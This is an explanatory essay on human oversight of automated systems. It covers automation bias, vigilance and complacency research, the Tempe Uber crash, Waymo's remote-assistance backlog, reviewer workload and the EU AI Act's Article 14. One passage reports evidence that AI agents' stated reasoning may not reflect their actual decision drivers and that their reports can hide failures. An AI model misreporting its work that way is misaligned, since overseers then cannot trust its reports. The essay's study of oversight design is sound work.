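Suppose the software carries out 300 of the 400 proposals automatically and sends 100 to the operator, who now has 288 seconds for each. Suppose also that it sorts them well, so that 90 percent of the errors are among those 100. On average, 1.8 errors per shift reach her and 0.2 are carried out without her review. If the extra time raises her catch rate from 60 to 80 percent, 0.56 errors pass in total, down from 0.8. If her catch rate stays at 60 percent, the total rises to 0.92. Fewer errors pass than before only if she catches more than two thirds of those that reach her.

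The sorting can also miss the proposals that need human review. If the company let the software act by itself whenever every line would stay below 96 percent of its limit, the software would disconnect Line B automatically, because it would assess the risk using the same outdated limit that made the proposal wrong.

The last remedy is to make operators justify their approvals. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking operators at high-stakes moments what assumption an approval rests on. Dratsch, quoted by Medical Xpress (2023), said that people who feel accountable for their decisions may be less prone to automation bias, though his mammography experiment compared correct and incorrect suggestions and did not vary accountability.

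Even 20 seconds of typing per proposal would take more than two hours of a shift with 400 proposals, and the operator would soon have a stock sentence to paste in, so the wording of the question matters. She could answer "Why is this safe?" by copying the 95 percent figure from the screen. If the form requires the current limit on Line C and the time of the log entry it came from, she has to open the log.

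## Awareness when a human watches and can intervene

In the veto version of the switching software, the operator can go through most of a shift without intervening. The software announces an action and starts a countdown, and the action is nearly always sound. But when the software is about to disconnect Line B because of an outdated limit, she has 60 seconds to catch the mistake. She has to pay attention for long periods to a process that rarely fails, and occasionally intervene quickly and correctly.

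The company will also find it hard to tell how well she is watching, because an operator who checks an action and lets it pass leaves the same record as one who isn't watching.

### Vigilance decrement and complacency

The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study how well people keep watching for occasional signals. In experiments he published in 1948, people watched a simulated radar display called the Clock Test. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. He found a similar decline when people listened for sounds. Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement and have since found it in work closer to oversight, such as detecting computer intrusions and running partly automated trains.

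It is less certain how steep the decline is outside simple laboratory tasks. An early critic objected that realistic simulations of radar and sonar watches usually showed no decline, and only occasionally a slow one. But when 52 people later watched a simulated air traffic control display for two hours, they took significantly longer to notice changes as the session went on. A grid operator's screen is more like that display than like the Clock Test, so a grid company should expect some decline but can't assume it will be 10 percent in half an hour.

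Complacency is insufficient monitoring by someone who assumes, without good grounds, that the machine is working properly. It overlaps with automation bias but differs from the vigilance decrement, which grows with time on watch and can occur without automation. Complacency comes from experience with the machine, so a well-rested operator can be complacent from the first minute of her shift.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions. The researchers measured how well participants noticed the malfunctions that the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and alternated between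 low and high every ten minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, people using an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people using one whose reliability changed. Some people in the constant group had a consistently poor routine, so trust in a good machine may not fully explain the difference. Perhaps people look less often at anything that behaves the same way all the time.

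When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Complacency in this experiment therefore seems to have depended on people having other tasks. This is a problem for companies, which often buy automation to free people for other work. Each session lasted only half an hour, so the result does not show that an operator with no other work would stay alert all night.

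### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. The system did all the driving on routes that Uber had mapped, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the operator had to watch the road and the system. Uber required her to keep her hands hovering above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake, and to take over in an emergency. She also had to record unusual events on a tablet.

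Instead, her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the phone, including 23 glances in the last three minutes. The table sets out her final glance alongside the system's data.

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
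| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
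| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over | Begins to steer left |

An attentive operator would probably have had time to prevent the crash. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and Herzberg would then have been visible on a road with working streetlights. Full braking from 44 miles per hour would have stopped the car in about two seconds, leaving almost two seconds to react. The NTSB put the time available to notice her and begin responding at 2 to 4 seconds, because an operator who had seen her during the bend would have had longer.

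The agency called the operator's distraction a typical effect of complacency. That fits better than the vigilance decrement, which explains little here because the show had started before the car reached a public road that evening. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and Uber's vehicles had covered it about 50,000 times, so she had good reason to think the car could usually manage without her. Still, one crash can't show how much of her behaviour came from trust in the car and how much from boredom or a willingness to break the rules.

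Uber's engineers had made the car depend heavily on the operator. The software did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second the system relied on the operator to take over but didn't alert her. It was also not designed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

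Volvo's automatic braking could have acted as a backup, but Uber had disabled it whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies thought the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes might receive conflicting commands. In later simulations by Volvo, its braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed ideal sensors, but independent tests on a closed course also found that a standard car would avoid a crash dummy or slow down significantly before hitting it.

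Uber had also removed a human backup, a second employee who sat in the passenger seat until the autumn of 2017 and recorded events on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and had the person in the driver's seat record events as well, which let it run more test vehicles. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as GM's subsidiary Cruise, used two people.

If two operators had each looked down 34 percent of the time, independently of each other, both would have been looking down at once about 12 percent of the time (0.34 × 0.34). In practice, colleagues affect each other's behavior. They might distract each other, but a colleague in the next seat might have stopped her from watching television at all.

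Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber still caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones, and dismissed nine of them. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video. The operator had received a performance reward a few months earlier.

The agency named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause. Its contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and inadequate measures against their complacency. That order is reasonable for explaining one crash, but I think Uber's decisions matter more for designing an oversight role, because the next operator will also look away sometimes and the company can plan for that.

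The NTSB also found driver inattention and over-reliance on automation among the probable causes of two crashes that did not involve test vehicles, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. Both cars could steer and respond to slowing traffic but required the driver to watch constantly. We can't learn from crash investigations how often such supervision works, because there is no crash to investigate when a driver intervenes in time.

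### One person, many machines

Uber's operator had one car to watch, but companies often want one person to supervise several machines. Robotics researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of machines one person can manage. They estimate it from neglect time, which is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long a person needs to check the machine and set it going again.

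Suppose the neglect time is five minutes and the interaction time is one minute. After she has dealt with a machine, she has five minutes before it needs her again. In that time she can give one minute each to five others, so she can manage six in total:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 5 ÷ 1 + 1 = 6

This works only if the machines need attention one at a time. If both times instead vary randomly around the same averages, a standard queueing model with exponential distributions predicts that she will already be busy about 72 percent of the time when a machine needs attention. The average wait before she starts on it is about 1.4 minutes. This does little harm if the machine is a robot that stops until she comes, but it could be serious if the machine keeps going.

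Failures that share a cause are worse still because they tend to occur together. If all six machines need her at once, the last one waits five minutes. Machines that use the same software or data are especially likely to fail together. For example, one outdated limit for Line C could spoil proposals for several nearby lines.

The formula's inputs are often too optimistic as well. Interaction time should include the time she needs to remember what a machine was doing. If that adds a minute, her fan-out falls to 3.5 (5 ÷ 2 + 1), so she can manage three machines. Neglect time is also hard to estimate when a machine can fail without warning. For oversight, it has to reflect how long a mistake can go unnoticed before it does harm, which may be a few seconds in city traffic.

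Mitchell and colleagues note that AI agents produce output faster than people can review it. An agent's interaction time can therefore be longer than its neglect time. Suppose an agent produces ten minutes of reading for every five minutes it works. Its fan-out is 1.5, so a careful person can supervise only one such agent, and it has to wait while she reads. If it doesn't wait, she falls an hour behind for every hour it works. Ten such agents would produce 20 hours of reading in an hour.

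Nobody would read all of it. She could sample the output or rely on automated tests, which may be enough for work that is easy to undo. But she would then be checking results after the agents had acted, too late to stop most individual actions. Checking each agent separately can also miss failures that arise between them, such as one agent not passing on information that another needs.

Baum and Laux suggest that limits set in advance may still work for AI agents that act too quickly, or on too large a scale, for people to correct them as they work. A company could, for example, stop its agents from deleting files outside one folder, however many agents it runs. Such a limit needs no human attention while the agents are working, but it protects only against dangers somebody has foreseen.

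### Two countdowns at once

In the earlier example, the operator needed 75 seconds to deal with the proposal about Line B, too long for a 60-second veto window. Suppose the company keeps the shift log open on a second screen, so that she finds the note about Line C in 10 seconds instead of 40. She now needs 45 seconds, including 15 to notice the announcement, and has 15 seconds to spare.

Then the software announces two actions at once. She notices both after 15 seconds, and each takes her 30 seconds to check. She finishes checking the first at 45 seconds and the second at 75, after the software has already carried out the second action. To check both in time, she would have only 22.5 seconds for each.

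Her average workload would not reveal this problem. If announcements arrive at random, on average once every ten minutes, she receives 48 in an eight-hour shift and spends 36 minutes on them. But about once per shift, an announcement arrives less than 15 seconds after the previous one, and she cannot check both before their windows close. Most of the unchecked actions will be harmless because most actions are sound. In a storm, however, several lines may overload together, so announcements would cluster when mistakes could do the most damage.

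She could veto both actions in a few seconds without checking them, but the problems they were meant to solve would remain. A better design would start the second countdown only after the first had ended. She would then have a full minute to check each action, but the second overload could last up to a minute longer. The company would need a different arrangement for emergencies that require faster action.

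### Remedies

Alerts can counter inattention, but only if the system detects the problem in time. About 19 minutes before the crash in Tempe, the driving system warned the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. But the system didn't detect the danger to Herzberg until 1.2 seconds before impact. An alert at that moment would have come too late if the operator had again needed three seconds, though she might have reacted faster to an emergency.

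Making alerts more sensitive creates false alarms. Suppose one announcement in 1,000 from the switching software is dangerous, and a separate program flags 90 percent of the dangerous ones but also 5 percent of the sound ones. In 1,000 announcements it would raise about 51 alarms, and on average only 0.9 would be genuine. The operator would soon learn to expect a false alarm, even though the program seems accurate. She would also still have to think through each alert herself, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that people don't easily switch from quick, habitual judgement to careful reasoning in the middle of a task.

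Attention monitoring detects when someone stops looking. After the Tempe crash, Uber installed cameras that alerted operators who looked away from the road for several seconds and sent a report to their supervisors. If the operator in the crash had also watched her phone on an earlier trip, the cameras would probably have caught her then. The NTSB said that the cameras and the return of a second operator began to address the problem.

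A camera can check where someone is looking but not what she understands. In the control room, an operator who stared at the software's screen without thinking would pass the check, while one who turned away to read a paper shift log would fail it. The check could therefore do harm by discouraging operators from looking at the log, the only place where a glance could have helped.

Rotation addresses the vigilance decrement by replacing people before their attention fades. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it for people who oversee AI agents, along with training to recognise signs of fatigue. After the crash, Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. That may reduce tiredness, but Mackworth found that vigilance declined within half an hour, so the limit is far too long to prevent the decline.

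Much shorter watches are expensive if each new operator first needs time to understand the situation. Suppose she needs 15 minutes alongside the person she is replacing and then watches for 30 minutes. The company pays for 45 minutes of work for every 30 minutes of cover, so it needs 50% more staff. Rotation also does little to reduce complacency, since the replacement is probably also used to a machine that rarely fails.

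For reducing complacency, adaptive automation looks more promising in principle. The level of automation changes during the shift, so that the person does some of the work by hand and has a reason to pay attention. In the 1993 experiment, people noticed more failures when the automation's reliability varied, but the experiment did not test changes in how much of the work was automated. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues treated the two as separate questions in *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, and no company would want to make its software less reliable on purpose. A grid company could have operators do the switching by hand during quiet periods, then measure whether they catch more planted errors afterwards.

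A display of what the machine plans to do lets the operator check the plan before the machine acts. The tablet in Uber's car showed the route and the car's movement. If it had also shown how the software classified each object, the operator might have seen the label for Herzberg change repeatedly more than two seconds before impact. But she would have had to look away from the road to read it, and she could have seen Herzberg directly by watching the road.

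An AI agent's stated plan may also be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that an agent's written reasoning does not always reflect what drove its actions, and that its reports can hide failures. Overseers therefore need a record of the agent's actions that doesn't depend on the agent's account.

The veto version of the switching software already announces that it will disconnect Line B. The announcement would be more useful if it also gave the figure the software relied on and its age: "Line C limit: 400 megawatts, last confirmed 11 days ago." The operator would still need to know that a crew had been working on the line that afternoon, but she would have a reason to open the log.

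## Awareness when no human is watching

In the log version of the switching software, the operator has no duty to watch. The software disconnects Line B and records the action while she does other work. At that moment, she knows the grid only as she remembers it from the last time she looked.

Other designs also let people stop watching but require them to act later. A driver may read behind the wheel until the car alerts her to take over. A remote agent may know nothing about a car until the car sends a question. A reviewer sees the records of a system's actions after those actions have taken effect.

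### The driver who has stopped watching

Some automated cars let the driver do other things and issue a take-over request when they reach a situation they can't handle. At that point the driver knows where she is going and perhaps what the traffic was like when she last looked up. She still has to find out which lanes are free, how fast the car behind is approaching, and why her car issued the request.

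*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defined take-over time as the time from a request to take over, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The 520 mean times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

The longest mean take-over time came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers generally took longer when they had more time, averaging 3.95 seconds in low-urgency situations and 2.25 seconds in highly urgent ones. Drivers with time to spare may use it to check the mirrors or adjust the seat, so a slow take-over can be a careful one. Some studies found that drivers under pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

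Holding a device such as a phone added about 1.3 seconds to the time drivers needed to take over. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over in an experiment than the first. Most of the studies tested the same people under several conditions, so their averages probably underestimate how long a driver who hasn't had a request for months would take.

Take-over time also measures when a driver acts, which may be before she understands the situation. In some studies, it ends when she has turned the wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way. She could do either by reflex after two seconds and need several more to notice a lorry in the next lane. Earlier reviewers judged that a fully distracted driver needs at least 7 seconds to take over successfully, or that 10 seconds seems adequate.

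Zhang and colleagues decline to name a safe figure because crashes depend on the slowest drivers, not the average. If take-over times averaged 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and followed a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about one driver in 50 would need more than 7 seconds. The published averages also leave out drivers who never reacted.

Newer work gives similar reasons for caution. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when nothing was urgent. It also cites evidence that take-over time alone doesn't show whether a take-over is safe, because the driver's understanding of the situation matters too. The review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) notes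 that take-over times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. Only five of the 129 studies in the 2019 analysis used a real car.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that engineers should try to give drivers more time, for example with longer-range sensors. That seems right, since a better alarm can get drivers' hands on the wheel sooner but can't do much to help them understand the road faster.

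### The remote agent who answers when asked

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, employs "fleet response" agents who answer questions from its cars, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). An agent may never have seen the street where the car is and has to work out what is happening there from what the car transmits. If the car waits for the agent's answer, the agent is in the loop for that decision, even though nobody is watching the rest of the drive.

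On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked an agent in Michigan whether the bus had "active signals". The agent answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB, but did not crash. The car was right to stop, but the agent overruled it with a poorer view of the situation. Distance can't fully explain the error, because several other vehicles also passed the bus, including one directly behind the Waymo.

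Remote agents also can't help with emergencies that last a second or two. When a Waymo car hit a student on foot in Santa Monica, it braked and stopped by itself. The NTSB reports that the agent called the emergency services and directed the car to the kerb afterwards.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a remote agent to confirm that they may proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in these requests created a backlog.

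Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator more detail. The cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, replies slowed, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 cars that drove in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they could not proceed without outside help. More than 96 percent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion.

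The remaining stops caused problems for other people. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stationary Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. A company could easily get the staffing wrong, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 800 cars each drive for two hours between questions, and an agent takes 30 seconds to answer each one. Ten agents would be busy only a third of the time, so the company might reasonably think it had more than enough.

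Now suppose a power cut makes each car request help after every ten minutes of driving. The fan-out formula gives 21 cars per agent (10 ÷ 0.5 + 1), or 210 for ten agents. With 800 cars on the road, the ten agents handle 20 requests a minute, so each car gets help only once every 40 minutes. It drives for ten of those minutes and waits for 30, so about 600 cars are standing still at any moment.

Waymo could hire enough agents for the worst day, but they would have almost nothing to do on other days. It chose instead to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and lets them cross dark signals with fewer requests. A sudden rise in requests also alerts its staff. The confirmations were a precaution from the early days of the service, so dropping some of them may be sensible. But this removes a human check in the unusual conditions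 Waymo introduced it for, and the 7,000 crossings don't show how often an agent's answer prevented a mistake.

### The reviewer who reads the record

A reviewer may not know about a failure when it happens. She has to reconstruct the situation from records, usually without the time pressure that a driver or remote agent faces. Baum and Laux call this asynchronous correction, because it changes what the system does later.

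Reviews are good at finding patterns. Suppose the log version of the switching software takes 1,200 actions a day and a reviewer checks a random 60 of them. If one action in 200 is wrong, she should find about nine mistakes in 30 days. If the software deteriorates until one in 50 is wrong, she should find about 36, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. She could detect this drift by checking only 5 percent of the actions.

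She has only a one in 20 chance of checking the disconnection of Line B, and she would be too late to prevent it. She might also not recognise the mistake, because the software would record that Line C reached 95 percent of its limit, which looks like a success unless she compares the entry with the shift log.

A review also achieves little if nobody acts on it. On 8 June 2025, six months before the power cut, San Francisco's dispatchers spent a total of 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo's hotline during another emergency without getting an effective response. A review of that afternoon could have shown that the hotline was a weak point. In Austin, school officials had reported at least 19 violations around school buses, and Waymo issued a recall and a software update in December. The incidents continued, according to the trade publication School Bus Fleet.

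Access to records can be another obstacle. San Francisco wants to know where the cars stopped during the power cut, and for how long, so that it can plan for larger emergencies, but Waymo treats its detailed stoppage data as confidential. The city's own records undercount the stoppages because its staff were busy dealing with the emergency.

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, studied how reviewers experience their work. For three months they followed eight tutors on a university statistics course whose 159 students used an AI learning assistant. Besides teaching and marking, each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and comment on how the assistant should have behaved. The tutors skipped most of the 2,493 interactions from that period.

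The tutors found the work manageable but repetitive, and one compared it to a chore. They also couldn't tell whether their comments made any difference. Their comments led to only one change, in week nine, when the researchers revised the assistant's instructions so that it gave shorter explanations and less revealing hints.

The tutors also disagreed about what counted as a mistake. One noticed having judged the same behaviour to be a problem in one chat but not in another. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can settle this, because someone responsible for the assistant has to decide what it should do. The lack of a fixed standard would also make the drift calculation above unreliable, since a reviewer couldn't count mistakes consistently.

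In week nine the researchers also added several features to the interface. The tutors particularly liked a filter that let them choose conversations by properties such as length. This made the work more interesting, but reviewers who pick the interesting cases no longer see a random sample, so they can't use those cases to estimate how often the system goes wrong. A company could assign some cases at random and let reviewers choose the rest.

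The study covered eight tutors on one course, so it can't show how common these problems are. It examined the tutors' experience of the work and didn't measure how many of the assistant's errors they caught.

### Ten minutes to understand, three minutes to act

Suppose the log version of the switching software can't find a way to keep every line within its limit, so it calls the operator. She needs three minutes to see which lines are in service and how heavily loaded they are, four to read what the software has done since noon, and three to check the shift log and choose an action. These steps take ten minutes, but Line A will disconnect after three minutes of overload, and its power will shift to other lines. Ten minutes isn't slow compared with the time Bainbridge's plant operators took to get a feel for their process.

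The operator is seven minutes too late, so the company can't count her as a safeguard against this failure. Even if training and a better screen halved her time to five minutes, she would still be two minutes late. The software would have to call her at least seven minutes earlier, or put the grid into a safe state by itself and keep it there until she is ready. If ten minutes is only her average, the safe state has to last considerably longer, because on some evenings she will need more time.

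When a car can't continue a trip, it should reach a safe state, which engineers call a "minimal risk condition". The obvious choice is to stop. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has argued for years that the concept needs a minimum standard (*On Waymo's Traffic Jams*). Automated vehicles have their own scale, separate from the ten levels of automation. A level 4 car on this scale can reach a minimal risk condition without a person, while a level 3 car may need a driver to take over. Smith says that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3.

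A state that is safe for one machine can also become dangerous when many machines enter it together. One stationary taxi is a nuisance, but in San Francisco some of the taxis blocked each other. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of them could obstruct emergency routes after an earthquake or a flood. Engineers therefore have to test the safe state with the whole fleet stopped at once.

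Stopping doesn't make a power grid safe the way pulling over can make a car safe. If the software stopped switching, Line A would remain overloaded. The company would have to prepare another fallback, such as automatically reducing the output of a generator that feeds the line or, as a last resort, cutting off a few customers in a planned order. Both cost money, but they limit the damage without anyone having to understand the situation within three minutes.

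### The case for leaving people out

The best argument for the out-of-the-loop model is that a company using it doesn't claim a human safeguard it lacks. If the company admits that nobody can intervene in time, it has to make the machine safe enough without human intervention. Uber's software in Tempe instead depended on an operator who wasn't watching. Admitting that no human can intervene also protects staff, because nobody can then blame an operator for failing to stop what she had no chance to stop.

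The argument fails if the company depends on people but doesn't count them. School Bus Fleet reports that a US Senate investigation has raised concerns about how robotaxi companies use remote operators. At a San Francisco hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how many remote operators it has per car, according to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA. Staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand after the power cut, and emergency crews moved at least two of them. In practice, the safe state relied partly on those crews, although city officials said removing the cars was not the city's responsibility. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor quoted by Insurance Journal, thinks the episode shows that regulators should control how companies use remote operation.

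A system that doesn't need people in an emergency still has to recognise the emergency. The switching software still has the outdated limit for Line C, so it would neither call the operator nor enter a safe state while the damaged line overheated. A temperature sensor on the line could trigger the safe state without using that limit, but the company would have to install it before knowing which line would be damaged.

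## What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

A temperature sensor on Line C, a second screen for the shift log and a second operator would all cost money. If the switching software is high-risk, Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets a minimum level of oversight, so the software's supplier and the grid company can't decide how much to provide on cost alone. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as it stood on 27 July 2026, has five paragraphs, none of which uses the word "loop".

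### Oversight that reduces risk

Under paragraph 1, providers must design a high-risk system so that natural persons, meaning human beings and not companies, can oversee it effectively while it is in use. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025), an analysis of the drafts up to early 2024, reports that the first draft was less clear on this point because it gave the task to the system's "user", which could have been a company.

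The article doesn't define "effectively", but under paragraph 2 the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The EU expert group's 2019 guidelines had also linked oversight to human autonomy. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) point out in *Better together?* that the Act doesn't state human autonomy as an aim of oversight.

Under paragraph 2, the operator's consent to disconnecting Line B matters only if it makes harm less likely or less severe. If the aim were autonomy, her consent might be valuable even if she never caught a mistake, because a person would have made the decision. The distinction is less sharp for decisions about people, because someone refused a loan by a bank's software could argue that a human hearing is itself part of her fundamental rights.

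Paragraph 2 covers risks from a system's intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification, the intended purpose includes the conditions of use in the provider's instructions. If the instructions require up-to-date limits, running the software with the old limit for Line C is arguably misuse. But a provider can easily foresee that somebody will forget to enter the new limit, so oversight has to address the risk either way.

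The paragraph also stresses risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. No test before the sale could have revealed that a crew would find damage on Line C that afternoon, so even thoroughly tested software can leave risk for the operator to reduce. A supplier might still argue that little risk remains, and the expert group accepted a version of this argument because it thought that more testing could make up for less oversight.

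### What the provider and the deployer each have to do

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. It gives no scale of autonomy, but Griesel and Matschak take it to mean that more automation calls for more oversight. The veto version acts unless the operator vetoes the action, so its supplier would presumably have to do more to help the operator than the approval version's supplier would.

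The provider can build oversight measures into the system, where that is technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. For example, it could build in a display showing the age of each limit, or identify a check in which someone at the grid company compares the limits with the shift log every morning. The provider has to identify both kinds of measure before the sale, so if it chooses badly, the deployer starts with a system that is hard to oversee.

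Paragraph 3 allows either kind of measure or both, so a supplier might write a few procedures and leave the rest to its customer. Article 13 requires the supplier to describe the oversight measures in the instructions for use, but a measure described there may still be unworkable. If the instructions told the operator to check all 400 proposals in a shift against the log, which she doesn't have time to do, the supplier could hardly claim that the system allowed effective oversight.

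The deployer's main duty, under Article 26, is to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support". The operator could know the grid well, practise regularly and have full authority to refuse a proposal, but still lack support if she has too little time to use that authority. A regulator could reasonably object to her workload on this ground.

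Griesel and Matschak note that Article 26 leaves open how many overseers a deployer needs and whether the deployer can outsource the job. The European Parliament wanted a stricter rule requiring deployers with control over a system to implement oversight in accordance with Article 14 and give overseers the resources they needed. The negotiators dropped this wording, although the requirement in Article 26 to give overseers "support" may cover some of the same duties.

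Griesel and Matschak explain that under Recital 73, which they cite by its earlier number, 48, systems should also, where appropriate, have built-in constraints that the systems themselves cannot override, and should respond to the human operator. A rule that the software may never load a line above 90 percent of its limit would be such a constraint. A recital is part of a law's preamble and helps courts interpret the law, but creates no duty by itself.

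### Five abilities

Paragraph 4 lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables them to do it. The features in the table are only examples, since the Act doesn't prescribe any particular feature.

| Ability | What the operator might need from the switching software |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults | A warning that it relies on limits people type in, and a signal when a limit is old |
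| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | A reminder that a convincing proposal can rest on bad data |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | The figures behind "95 percent", which show that it assumes a limit of 400 megawatts |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A way to refuse a proposal or reconnect Line B |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A stop control, and a fallback that deals with overloads after she uses it |

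The wording of the first ability became less demanding during drafting. The Commission proposed that overseers should "fully" understand a system's capacities and limitations, and the Parliament preferred "sufficiently". The final text requires a proper understanding of the relevant ones. Full understanding would have been impossible for many AI systems, because even their own engineers can't explain every output. The operator also doesn't need full understanding, because the limitation that matters for Line C can be explained in one sentence.

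The fifth ability also changed. Stopping a system abruptly can be dangerous, for instance when it monitors a patient's vital signs during an operation, so the final text requires the system to halt in a safe state. The Parliament wanted a further exception for cases where human interference would increase the risk or make the system perform worse. The final text omits this exception, a choice that Griesel and Matschak find hard to understand.

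The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" may have some of the same effect. The Act applies it to all five abilities without explaining it. Read narrowly, it affects only how far a provider must go in supporting each ability, but a broader reading would let a provider leave out an ability that would be harmful or pointless in a particular system. The provider would still have to justify the omission, and Griesel and Matschak expect demanding standards because Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems.

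The Parliament wanted to write proportionality into paragraph 1, but the negotiators moved it to the later paragraphs, which suggests that it does not qualify the requirement of effective oversight. A provider could argue that a particular measure costs too much, but it would be harder to argue that effective oversight as a whole does. Putting a date beside each limit costs very little, so it would be difficult to call that disproportionate. Installing temperature sensors on every line in the country might be disproportionate.

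### What the automation-bias clause can require

The second ability in paragraph 4 is to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The reference to automation bias was already in the Commission's draft of April 2021, and they found little in the legislative history to explain why lawmakers chose only this bias.

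The Act defines automation bias as automatically relying or over-relying on a system's output. This covers errors of commission, such as approving the wrong proposal about Line B. It may not cover errors of omission, unless a court treats the software's silence as an output.

Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is that the clause addresses the provider when it should address the deployer instead, or at least as well. The provider controls the design, interface and instructions, but the deployer controls the workload, training and choice of staff, which also affect automation bias. Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias, but they argue that deployers still have a duty to make overseers aware of it, because the competence and support Article 26 requires should be read together with Article 14. They present this interpretation as plausible but not settled.

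The easiest way to comply with the clause on automation bias would be a notice telling operators that people tend to trust machines too much. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will do nothing more. They argue that because paragraph 1 requires effective oversight, a provider must also find out whether its measures work. A provider could reply that the clause requires only awareness, and that an operator can know about automation bias and still approve the wrong proposal. The trial of physicians trained in AI, described earlier, supports the second point.

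Even if a court reads the clause on awareness narrowly, the provider may still breach paragraph 1 if automation bias makes oversight of its system ineffective.

Proving a violation would be difficult. One bad approval can't prove that the operator was biased, because she might have been tired or have misread the log. Experiments on her workplace would probably be too slow and expensive for a court case. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine the information she received and the time stamps of her decisions. If she approved hundreds of proposals in two seconds each, an expert might infer that she wasn't reading them.

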